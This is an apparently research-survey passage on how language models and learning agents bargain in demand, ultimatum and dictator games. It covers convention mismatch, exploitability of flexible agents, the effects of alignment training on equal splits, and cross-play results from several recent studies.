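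| Row player accepts | Column player: utilitarian only | Column player: inequity-averse only | Column player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing, a utilitarian row player with an inequity-averse column player, scores 0.12. Making only the column player flexible raises this to 0.69, and making only the row player flexible raises it to 0.91. The reverse pairing, an inequity-averse row player with a utilitarian column player, scores 0.92, so the disagreement does little harm there. This is probably because the row player gains more from the cooperation coins, so each agent in that pairing follows the principle that favours the other.

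Finding a common function can take time. If two agents accept the same two functions and draw again at random after every mismatch, they have a 1 in 2 chance of matching on each draw. If each accepts five functions and they share only one, the chance is 1 in 25. Stastny and colleagues suggest favouring the functions that a partner is more likely to use, but this makes an agent easier to exploit.

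### Why stubborn agents can exploit flexible ones

The working draft by Stastny and colleagues shows the problem with a simple protocol for the concert game. Before playing, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the sets overlap, the agents choose at random from the functions they share, and otherwise each follows its default policy. Here are the payoffs when each agent either insists on the function it prefers or accepts both:

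| | Player 2 insists on inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on utilitarian** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When both agents are flexible, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.5. Either can do better by insisting while the other stays flexible, which raises player 1's payoff to 4 or player 2's to 2. If both insist, they get nothing. Flexibility therefore replaces the original bargaining problem with a new one over who should be flexible.

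Whether a player earns more by insisting or by accepting both depends on how often its partner insists. If player 2 insists with probability s, player 1 earns an average of 4(1 − s) by insisting and 3(1 − s) + 2s by accepting both. Insisting is better when s is below 1/3, and the same threshold applies to player 2. If both insisted exactly a third of the time, neither could gain by insisting more or less often, and one meeting in nine would fail.

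Being flexible about which agreement to accept is risky only when the available agreements favour different players. If two agents get 1 each for making the same choice and don't care which choice it is, accepting either option is never worse than insisting on one.

Stastny and colleagues also showed that the trade-off limits any pair of unexploitable agents. Suppose player 1's policy comes from a utilitarian equilibrium and player 2's from an inequity-averse one. Player 1 can't earn more with this partner than it would have earned in the inequity-averse equilibrium, because otherwise it would have had a reason to deviate from that equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't earn more than it would have earned in the utilitarian equilibrium. In the concert game, this limits player 1's payoff to 2 and player 2's to 1, a total of 3 out of a possible 5. An agent that does better than this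 with strangers must give up some of its protection against exploitation.

The actual result can be much worse than the limit. Under some conditions, two agents that permanently punish any departure from their own convention will each treat the other's convention as a departure, so both will punish forever. In divide-the-dollar, the harshest punishment is to demand everything, so both would get nothing from then on.

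Language models trained by reinforcement learning show a similar weakness. In one of the games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 each when paired with one another. Against agents trained selfishly, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. Agents trained to reciprocate earned 26.2 against selfish opponents, who earned 30.0. When requests exceed the amount available, this game divides it in proportion to the requests, so the cooperative agents lost by asking for too little, not because bargaining failed.

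### Could the agents simply talk?

Talking would prevent many of these failures. Two agents trained on different conventions for divide-the-dollar could exchange one message each and agree to demand half. In an asymmetric game, however, each could use its message to announce the demand it prefers, and the agents would still have to decide which announcement to follow.

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that this difficulty can recur at every level. A rule for choosing between conventions favours one side, so the agents must bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. In practice, this regress can end if one agent credibly commits first, because the other then does best to go along. Torges also suggests that developers may find it easier to agree in advance, because they know less about which arrangement would favour them, so the options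 seem closer to equally good.

Evidence suggests that language models coordinate much better when they can talk, but still often fail. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models claim resources from a shared pool for their own private projects. As in a demand game, both got nothing if their claims on any resource exceeded the supply. When their goals conflicted most, letting each model send up to five messages raised efficiency from 18% to 63% and the share of rounds with compatible claims from 22% to 70%.

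Many of those failures came after the models had apparently reached an agreement. Across all the games with messages, a model used as a judge found abandoned agreements in 42% of failed rounds. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a division ignored its own proposal and calculated a new claim. In a further experiment with two different models, showing each model the other's projects cut failures from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds but barely changed how often the models abandoned agreements. Negotiating agents may therefore need a way to make agreements binding in addition to exchanging messages.

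Agents could read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can do this and can renegotiate when their default choices would lead to a bad outcome. It proves that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that renegotiates. Renegotiation limits the losses from incompatible choices without requiring the players to agree beforehand on a particular improvement. However, the programs must be open to inspection, which competing companies might refuse.

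### Could they keep learning?

Agents could also adapt to a new partner after release, and a simple calculation suggests that this can repair failed bargains quickly. Suppose each agent in the three-demand game estimates the average reward of each demand, moves an estimate 10% of the way towards each new reward, and usually makes the demand with the highest estimate. Suppose also that its partner in training always demanded the complementary share.

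An agent used to getting 2/3 of the surplus values that demand at 0.67 and a demand of 1/2 at 0.50. When it meets an agent used to the equal split, their demands exceed the surplus and the first three rounds fail. These failures lower the first agent's estimate for 2/3 to 0.49, so it switches to 1/2. The other agent still prefers 1/2, so they reach the equal split. Two agents that both demand 2/3 also reach the equal split after three failures.

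Under-claiming takes much longer to correct. An agent used to getting 1/3 has learned that higher demands earn nothing. If it meets a partner that demands 1/2, its demand for 1/3 still succeeds, and it needs 11 successful tries at 1/2 before it values 1/2 above 1/3. If it tries a random demand in 1% of rounds, this takes about 3,300 rounds.

Learning can also be much slower for agents that remember what their partner did. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learners to set prices for competing firms. Each learner chose among 20 prices based on both firms' last prices, so its table had 8,000 entries. Training partners learned to keep prices high, but when learners from different runs were matched, prices consistently fell to about the competitive level. Prices recovered if the new pairs kept updating their tables, but this took so many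 rounds that the researchers considered it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues had more success by restricting what the learners could see. When each learner could respond only to its own last price, high prices persisted after a change of partner in some versions of the market. The learners had to rely on simpler patterns that depended less on a particular partner. This result applies only partly to demand games, for the same reasons as the market study by Martin and colleagues.

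More sophisticated agents can adapt within a single game. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), agents that inferred their partner's strategy and chose a reply to it were playing an equilibrium 79% of the time after about 190 rounds of Battle of the Sexes, while agents using the basic method never did. The agents also had to learn the payoffs.

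An agent that adapts can end up with a smaller share than one that doesn't. In the three-demand calculation, if the agent demanding 2/3 has stopped learning, its partner's estimated payoff from demanding 1/2 falls below 1/3 after four failures, and the partner switches to demanding 1/3. Torges points out that insisting on a larger share can also benefit an agent that is still learning, if a few failed rounds lead its partner to accept less from then on.

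In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents trained against an adaptive partner learned to extort it. When two extorting agents met and continued to learn, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A fair result may therefore depend on both agents continuing to adapt.

### Recent results with unfamiliar partners

Recent tests with unfamiliar opponents mostly use markets, price haggling and simple matrix games, and their results are mixed. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which several software negotiators competed for scarce demand. A reinforcement learner trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals when rivals were present. A learner of the same design trained against rivals avoided that drop, but it did badly because its tournament inputs didn't match its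 training inputs. An agent can therefore fail against unfamiliar opponents for reasons unrelated to conventions or fairness.

Results from price haggling are more encouraging. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a language model as a buyer, then paired it with a stronger seller it had not met in training. The trained buyer closed 75% of deals, compared with 60.5% for the same model before training, and got better prices. But a haggling buyer can respond to each offer before committing, which a demand game doesn't allow. Also, only the buyer faced a new partner, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two trained agents have conflicting habits.

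Language models that have never trained as partners can do better with a different model than with a copy of themselves. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) combined separate models' answers to the same scenarios and found that mixing models lowered the share of choices with the highest total payoff from 63% to 57% overall, but raised it by 6 percentage points in Battle of the Sexes. In that game, two copies of a model often failed to coordinate because each chose the option that gave it the higher payoff, and this happened less often when models were mixed.

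## How much do language models ask for in a single encounter?

When a language model divides money once with a stranger, the split depends heavily on the model and on how the prompt describes the other player. Many models give away about half even when the recipient can't refuse. In one set of tests where the recipient could reject the offer, average offers ranged from 8% to 68% of the money. Researchers have run few one-shot demand games, so most evidence about what a model would demand comes from games in which it doesn't have to guess its partner's claim.

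### Gifts that nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say, so the amount given measures generosity alone. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models on the game in ten neutral wordings, with up to 100 answers per setting. Most models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, although a small Qwen model kept the larger share more often than the others did. Human dictators give away about 28% on average, but a model gives up nothing real by being generous because it can't spend the money.

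Assigning the model a role greatly changes how much it gives. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 with 15 opening prompts, most of them short character descriptions such as "ruthless equities trader" and "selfless philanthropist". They created 450 simulated participants by varying details such as capitalisation and the order of the options, and told every participant that its goal was to earn money for itself.

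| Role | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% |
| Cooperative | 38% |
| Control (no particular character) | 18% |
| Selfish | 5% |
| Competitive | 3% |

The model had five amounts to choose from, and most of its answers were either nothing or $2, which was half. The control group's 18% average therefore comes mainly from participants giving half about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The roles mostly changed how often the model chose the equal split, and it did not give significantly more in the altruistic roles than in the cooperative ones.

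A later model, Llama-3.1-8B, responded to roles in a similar way to GPT-3.5. It gave away 46% with no role, 49% when told to be generous and 22% when told to be selfish (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*). Telling it to be generous made little difference because it was already giving away close to half.

### Offers that the other player can reject

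In an ultimatum game, a proposer may offer half out of generosity or to avoid a rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI model. They ran each combination at least 50 times, with no memory carried over between runs. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

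| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In the payoff-maximising mode, which GPT-5 mini mostly followed, models offer very little and accept almost anything, as standard theory recommends for players who care only about money. In the human-like mode, models offer about half and turn down low offers. In the over-generous mode, proposers give away well over half. A single model could switch modes. Llama 3.3 70B gave away nearly everything when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended offering only about 20% of $10 when advising a person facing an AI.

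Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, although in theory the share shouldn't depend on the amount. Llama 3.2 3B's offers changed the most, from about 83% of $10 to 44% of $10,000. GPT-5 mini's offers stayed about the same, and Gemma's rose from about 15% to 32%.

Four models offered people 7 to 27 percentage points more than they offered AI responders. Gemma offered people 24 points less, and Llama 3.3 70B's offers to the two groups did not clearly differ.

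These factors also interact. When DeepSeek played for itself against a person, it offered about 50% at every stake. Against another AI, it offered about 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10% whatever the amount. These figures come from a regression on the stakes and player types, which accounts for 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers. The offers are therefore predictable from the prompt, even though they look erratic when averaged.

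A copy of DeepSeek would reject the 10% offer that DeepSeek advised a person to make. When it played for itself as the responder to a person's offer, DeepSeek accepted no less than 27% of $10 or 13% of $10,000. The offer a model recommends isn't necessarily one it would accept itself, and this mismatch matters even more in a demand game.

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of their possible earnings the proposers gave up. If the responder accepts any share of at least T, the most a proposer can earn is 1 − T. A proposer who earns π therefore gives up

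(1 − T − π) / (1 − T).

T is 25% for human responders and the model's own average minimum for AI responders. A proposer who offers a person 50% earns 50% when they could have earned 75%, so they lose a third of their possible earnings. A proposer who offers 20% earns nothing, because the person rejects any offer below 25%.

Playing for itself, Llama 3.3 70B gave up about 96% of its possible earnings, whether the responder was an AI or a person. Llama 3.2 3B gave up 47% against other AIs and 77% against people. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that alignment training, which rewards a model for helpful and polite answers, has made some models too generous to bargain well on a company's behalf. GPT-5 mini gave up 8% against other AIs and 60% against people, but it lost money against people because its offers were often too low, below the assumed 25% minimum. That loss would have been much smaller with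 a lower assumed minimum.

Comparing ultimatum offers with dictator gifts shows whether the threat of rejection affects how much a model offers. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games at stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, 150 times per condition. Five models offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (at all but the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, which the threat of rejection cannot explain.

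DeepSeek-R1 showed the sharpest contrast between the two roles, giving almost nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, it most often offered a single rupee but also made many larger offers, and its written reasoning included discussion of how little it could offer without being refused. Generosity therefore explains very little of its larger offers.

Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from an experiment with 916 people in Northeast India, whose wording was designed to draw out low offers. Four of the ten models still consistently offered more than the human proposers, and only two consistently offered less. The dictator prompt kept the word "proposer", so some models may have confused the two games. This confusion could explain similar amounts in both games, but not why five models gave more as dictators than as proposers.

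### When both players claim at once

The one-shot game most similar to a demand game is the Bargaining Table. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used it in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* to pair OpenAI's GPT-oss models with recorded human choices. Two players occupy positions on a 9-by-9 board with several disks of different values. Each privately assigns every disk to one player or the other. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

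Without special instructions, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8. A prompt variant called "greedy" lowered the larger model's average to 27.3 and the smaller one's to 25.3. It also hurt their partners in most cases.

The larger model performed about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player, so the layout of the board probably helped. Divide-the-dollar has no such cue. The penalty is also milder than in divide-the-dollar, because a conflict over one disk leaves the others unaffected. Still, this is better evidence about demand games than an ultimatum offer, because both players have to predict a claim they can't see.

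Models can do much worse when they have no shared cue. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins's resource game, pairs with strongly conflicting goals usually failed when they couldn't exchange messages, although their private projects also made a partner's claim harder to predict.

The ultimatum results suggest that models could demand too much or too little in divide-the-dollar. If two copies of GPT-5 mini each demanded the average share that model kept as a proposer, they would together demand about 185% of the surplus and get nothing. Two copies of Llama 3.2 3B would demand only 64%, leaving more than a third unclaimed. But the models might well make different demands when both players claim at the same time, and an average can hide very different choices. Affonso used true demand games, as did Potter and colleagues, but both studies used repeated rounds.

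### Why offers cluster near half

Human writing is an obvious source of the preference for equal splits. People treat fifty-fifty as the natural way to share something with a stranger, which makes it a focal point, a choice that stands out enough that each player expects the other to pick it. A model trained to continue human text should learn this. But people in dictator games give 28%, while many models give nearly half, so copying human behavior doesn't fully explain the results. The models would have to be following what people write about fairness more closely than how people behave.

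Half may also stand out because it is the middle of the range in a typical division game, rather than because it is fair. In one prompt from *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a dictator chooses among 21 gifts from $0 to $100, with $50 in the centre. Aharon and colleagues found that models strongly favoured central options on one set of questions where players were asked to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. An experimenter could check for this by allowing only demands from 40 to 100, which moves the centre to 70 without changing the equal split.

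Another explanation is alignment training, in which developers usually train a model further on human judgements of its answers. People strongly approve of equal splits. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), the average rating of a dictator's gift rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving half, then fell to 0.52 for giving one unit more than half. Training on such ratings would favour equal splits, but wouldn't by itself produce the 62% and 68% averages that Araujo and Uhlig found. Those could come from a more general tendency to please the other party, or from the limited ability of small models.

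The best evidence on what alignment training changes comes from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version of it with alignment training. They gave both versions the record of a game up to a human player's decision, measured the probability that each version assigned to the possible choices, and checked how well these probabilities matched what people had chosen. The results below exclude pairs that gave unreliable or uninformative predictions:

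| Human decisions | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
| Accepting or rejecting an offer, round 1 of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| The same decision from round 2 onwards | 82 | 4 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training moves a model towards how people think they should behave. This improves its predictions of simple, isolated decisions but worsens them once players start to retaliate or return favours. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions also correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium than the base models' did, averaging 0.41 against 0.28.

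This fits the idea that alignment training strengthens a preference for equal splits, but the support is indirect because the models predicted what people would do and made no demands of their own. Nash equilibrium is also a poor measure of fairness in divide-the-dollar, where a 90–10 split and an equal split are both equilibria.

Human text and alignment training could easily work together. In the standard theory that Shapira and colleagues cite, training with a penalty for moving too far from the base model leads to

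new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a base model demands half 40% of the time, raters score that answer 1 point above any other, and β is 0.5. Demanding half becomes e², or about 7.4, times more likely relative to the alternatives, and its probability rises to 83%. A modest habit learned from human text can become a near-certainty after training, even if raters prefer it only slightly.

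A model might also calculate that half is its best choice. Many of the explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected present a generous offer as a way to avoid rejection. But a demand below half is safer still, and half is the better choice only if the partner usually makes moderate demands. The calculation therefore has to assume such a partner from the start.

Some of the results are hard to explain as attempts to maximize earnings. Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to an AI responder, so that the person would be sure of getting something. A proposer trying to earn as much as possible would rarely need to offer that much. In dictator games, where the recipient can't refuse, many models still gave about half.

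Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find features in Llama-3.1-8B that differed between generous and selfish prompts. Features tied to fairness promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and features tied to self-interest promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal". Under the generous prompt, setting one group of features to their selfish-prompt values cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of the same size.

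They then combined the differences into a single adjustment to the model's activity. Applied in the generous direction, it moved dictator gifts towards an equal split and raised both ultimatum offers and the minimum that responders would accept. In the selfish direction, it lowered all three, and it hardly affected answers to three reasoning puzzles. So in this model the same internal features affect both gifts and offers, which makes fear of rejection unlikely to explain all of the generosity. But because the model had already been through alignment training, the experiment can't show whether these features came from that training or from human text.

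A model that reliably splits money equally may not favour equal outcomes in other tasks. According to Araujo and Uhlig, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that, unlike people, models rarely minimised inequality when allocating resources. Models may split a dollar in half simply because the question is common and that is the usual answer.

Some simple changes to a one-shot game with 100 tokens would separate the explanations better:

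| Change | Half is a focal point from human text | Alignment training rewards fairness | The model calculates its best demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the base version of the model | Still about 50 | 50 becomes less common | Depends on how well the base model reasons |
| Tell the model that its partner will demand 20 | About 50 | About 50 | 80 |
| Let the model decide alone, as a dictator | Gives about 50 | Gives about 50 | Gives nothing |

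The dictator game results are evidence against pure calculation as the explanation for many models, though not for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the other two explanations apart requires testing base models that make their own demands, and the right explanation could differ between models.

### Wording, and whether the model recognises the game

Small changes of wording can matter as much as changes to the game. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" for the money. Long system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) made several models more generous, even though the prompts didn't mention the game. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split throughout. Polachek and colleagues found that mentioning that the player already had 493 rupees lowered nearly every model's ultimatum offers, whereas human players'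 wealth had made no significant difference. Asking for a human-like decision raised the offers of seven of the ten models, including several that were already more generous than people.

Clear roles seem to make behaviour more stable. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), rewriting the prompts for a greedy GPT-4o proposer changed acceptance rates by at most 2 points. The study attributes the model's behaviour to alignment training, but a habit learned from ordinary text could be just as stable under rewording.

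Models' offers may also reflect textbooks and published experiments on these games. Araujo and Uhlig considered whether models were simply repeating human results and found little sign of it in their explanations. Offers also changed with the stakes and the opponent, which is further evidence against simple repetition. GPT-5 mini's explanations, however, often repeated the textbook theory that a rational responder accepts any positive amount. Other models misused the theory, for instance by mentioning tit-for-tat in a one-round game. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its offer.

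One way to reduce this problem is to use games that the models can't have seen. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, used human experiments published after their models' training data ended. They gave the models short descriptions of how earlier participants had behaved and asked them to simulate new participants. The best descriptions improved predictions when the rules of a game changed, but in a different kind of game they helped unevenly and sometimes made predictions worse. The study concerns simulated people, but it is another reason not to assume that a model's ultimatum offers predict its demands in a Nash demand game.

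A small change to the rules of divide-the-dollar would show whether a model is repeating a memorised answer. Suppose the prompt offers 100 tokens but says that both players get nothing if their demands total more than 80. A model that repeats the memorised answer of 50 would get nothing against a copy of itself, while two copies that calculated the equal split under the new rule would each demand 40 and receive it.

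## What do language models settle on when they bargain repeatedly?

Language models that play a demand game for several rounds usually fail to divide the whole surplus. In the largest study, models' average demands ranged from about a third of the money to just over half, so many pairs probably left some unclaimed. In a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs typically lost between a quarter and two fifths of the money.

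In a single round, a pair can lose money by demanding too much or too little in total. Over several rounds, it can also lose money when a player sees what its partner demanded and fails to adjust. The results so far give good evidence of pairs demanding too little, weaker evidence of pairs demanding too much, and very little evidence about how well models adjust.

### Average demands below half

In Affonso's demand game, two players divide 100 tokens in each of ten rounds and can see the full record of play. Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly cheaper versions, played every model in their group, including copies of themselves, five times per pairing. The other nine, all frontier models, played only against programs with fixed strategies, once per program.

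Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the tokens on average, and average demands in cross-play ranged from 32% to 51%. Players never receive more than they demand, so these averages set a ceiling on what a pair can share:

| Average demands | Most the pair can receive | Least the pair can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 64 | 36 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 28 |
| 41 and 41 | 82 | 18 |
| 32 and 51 | 83 | 17 |

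Any failed rounds would bring the pair's earnings below the maximum. Two agents that each demand 51 tokens in every round earn nothing, although their demands exceed the surplus by only two tokens.

A low demand can be the best reply to a high one. Against a partner that demands 64, for example, demanding 36 wastes nothing. Some of the Anthropic averages come from games against fixed programs. But when every model plays every other, low demands can't all be replies to high ones, because each demand a model faces is another model's demand. If the 16 models averaged 42, the average pair would lose at least 16 tokens per round. Affonso uses the same measure of demands for two other negotiation games, so the cross-play range may include those games too.

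These demands, made at the same time as the partner's, are much lower than the shares the same models kept in the ultimatum game. As proposers in that game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the tokens and kept 50% to 60%.

Caution is a sensible reason to ask for less in the first round. Suppose a partner never demands more than 64. A demand of 36 then always earns 36, and a demand of 50 earns more on average only if the partner demands at most 50 more than 72% of the time.

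Caution is harder to justify after the first round, because a successful higher demand raises the player's earnings in every remaining round. Suppose a player has been demanding 36, tries 50 in round 2 of 10, and goes back to 36 if that fails. The player loses 36 tokens once if the attempt fails, and gains 14 tokens in each of nine rounds, or 126 in all, if it succeeds and the partner doesn't raise its own demand. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 22% chance of working, and a player who has just seen its partner demand 36 has good reason to expect a better chance than that.

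Affonso's round-by-round tables cover games about cooperation but not the demand game, so they don't show whether models made low demands at first and gradually raised them or kept them low for all ten rounds.

### Cooperative models don't necessarily demand less

Affonso also measured how often the models cooperated in ten other games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' average demands stayed between 32% and 51% regardless of how often they cooperated, so Affonso concludes that willingness to cooperate and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate traits.

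The evidence for that conclusion is thin for the most cooperative models. The four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time were among the nine that played only against fixed programs, so they have no cross-play results. The most cooperative model with cross-play results, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 57% of the time. Comparing companies also suggests a possible link between cooperating more and demanding less. Anthropic's models cooperated the most on average and made fairly low demands, while OpenAI's newest models, some of which almost never cooperated, demanded more.

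Still, there is good reason to expect the link to be weak. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma always raises the partner's payoff, but a low demand helps the partner only if it prevents a failure or if the partner then asks for more. For example, if a player lowers its demand from 50 to 36 while its partner demands 50, the partner still gets 50 and the 14 tokens go to nobody.

The last round also creates different incentives in the two kinds of game. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in round 9 to zero in round 10, when its opponent could no longer punish it, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Players who have reached an exact split of the tokens have no such incentive to defect, because asking for more would leave them with nothing. But a pair that has settled at 36 and 36 leaves 28 tokens unclaimed, and in the last round either player could take them without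 fear of retaliation, though both would get nothing if both tried.

### What pairs of open-weight models earned

Potter and colleagues studied 23 open-weight models with 1 to 73 billion parameters. Each pair played at least four games of five rounds, with $1 to divide in each round, so a player who always gets half earns $2.50 per game. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their own money but didn't tell them at the start that the game would repeat, so the first demand was in effect a one-shot decision.

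Potter and colleagues mainly asked whether two models cooperate better when they represent text in similar ways. To measure similarity, they fed each model the same 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the numbers that each layer produced at the end of each passage. If a layer produces similar numbers for two passages, it represents them as similar.

They then compared the layers of two models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let Kᵢⱼ measure how alike passages i and j are in a layer of one model, and Lᵢⱼ how alike they are in a layer of the other, with both sets of numbers adjusted so that their averages are zero. Linear CKA is

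Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of passages. The result is 1 if the two layers have the same pattern of similarities, and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. A pair's overall score is the average over every combination of a layer from one model and a layer from the other. Even a copy scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. Phi-4 paired with itself had the highest score, 0.92, and two sizes of Gemma 3 had the lowest, 0.106, so models from the same family aren't always similar.

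To separate the effect of similarity from the fact that some models earn more with everybody, Potter and colleagues fitted a regression with an adjustment for each model. It predicts that each player earns

$1.47 + $0.44 × similarity

over five rounds. The 95% confidence interval for the $0.44 runs from $0.21 to $0.67.

| Pair | Similarity | Predicted earnings per player | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
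| Least similar | 0.106 | $1.52 | 61% |
| Most similar | 0.92 | $1.87 | 75% |
| Equal split in every round | – | $2.50 | 100% |

Moving from the least to the most similar pair adds about $0.36 per player, with an interval of $0.17 to $0.55 from the uncertainty in the slope. When the researchers measured similarity on mathematical problems or on questions about common misconceptions, the slope was smaller, between $0.23 and $0.26, but still statistically significant. Similarity probably helps, but even the most similar pairs are predicted to lose a quarter of the money.

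Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models earn more simply because they make similar demands, by adding the gap between the two players' demands to the regression. The gap did not predict earnings significantly, and the effect of similarity barely changed. However, the gap is a poor measure of whether demands are compatible. Demands of 50 and 50, 36 and 36, and 60 and 60 all have a gap of zero, yet the pairs receive 100%, 72% and none of the surplus. Demands of 60 and 40 have a gap of 20 and waste nothing. Similar models may still earn more because their demands come closer to using the whole surplus without exceeding it, so a better test would control for the total demanded.

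The early layers were most strongly associated with cooperation across the study's games. Potter and colleagues suggest that models cooperate better when they share a basic understanding of words. Such shared understanding could matter here because each model reads its partner's reasoning between rounds and must predict its next demand. Running the same pairs with the reasoning hidden would test this explanation.

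### Two rounds between Phi-3 and Gemma

One published transcript shows a pair of models, Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 1B, going wrong in different ways within two rounds.

In round 1, Phi-3 demanded $0.40. Its output gave the reason for leaving some room, which was that both players would get nothing if both asked for the whole dollar. Gemma demanded $0.50 without giving a reason. Both players received what they demanded, leaving $0.10 unclaimed.

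In round 2, Phi-3 took Gemma's earlier demand of $0.50 into account and raised its own slightly, to $0.45. If Gemma had repeated its demand, both would have received what they demanded, with five cents left over. Gemma instead demanded $0.75, again without explanation. The demands totaled $1.20, so both got nothing. Phi-3 then wrote that it should reassess its strategy.

Gemma's demand would have failed even if Phi-3 had stayed at $0.40. The best reply to Phi-3's first demand was $0.60, so Gemma was right to raise its demand but raised it too far. Phi-3 was also right to raise its demand, but it stopped short of $0.50. Over the two rounds the pair received $0.90 out of $2.00, and most of the loss came from the failed round.

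Showing Phi-3 its partner's reasoning didn't help, because Gemma gave almost none. The models also saw each other's reasoning only after both had committed to their demands, so even a detailed explanation would have described the last demand. Phi-3 would still have had to predict whether Gemma would change it.

### Telling the failures apart

Earnings alone don't show whether a pair demanded too much or too little. In each of these examples, both players earn $1.50 over five rounds:

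| Demands by both players | Average demand | Failed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 in every round | $0.30 | 0 |
| $0.50 in three rounds, $0.60 in two | $0.54 | 2 |
| $0.375 in four rounds, $0.60 in one | $0.42 | 1 |

The top row shows only under-claiming, the middle row only over-demanding, and the bottom row a mixture. A researcher could tell them apart by comparing average demands with average earnings, which differ only because of demands in failed rounds. But Affonso's published averages are for demands, while the main results of Potter and colleagues are for earnings.

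The average demands are good evidence of under-claiming, but they don't show how often demands failed. The average earnings fit several explanations. If no rounds had failed, players earning $1.52 to $1.87 would have demanded only 30 to 37 cents per round. If they had split the dollar equally in every successful round, 25% to 39% of rounds would have failed. The transcript includes both under-claiming and failed rounds, so both probably lowered earnings, but one transcript can't show how common each was.

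Whether players have failed to adjust depends on the order of their agreements and failures. Two players who fail twice at $0.60 and then settle on $0.50 have adjusted well, while two who start at $0.50 and fail in rounds 4 and 5 have abandoned a good agreement. Both pairs have the same averages, so telling them apart requires the demands from each round.

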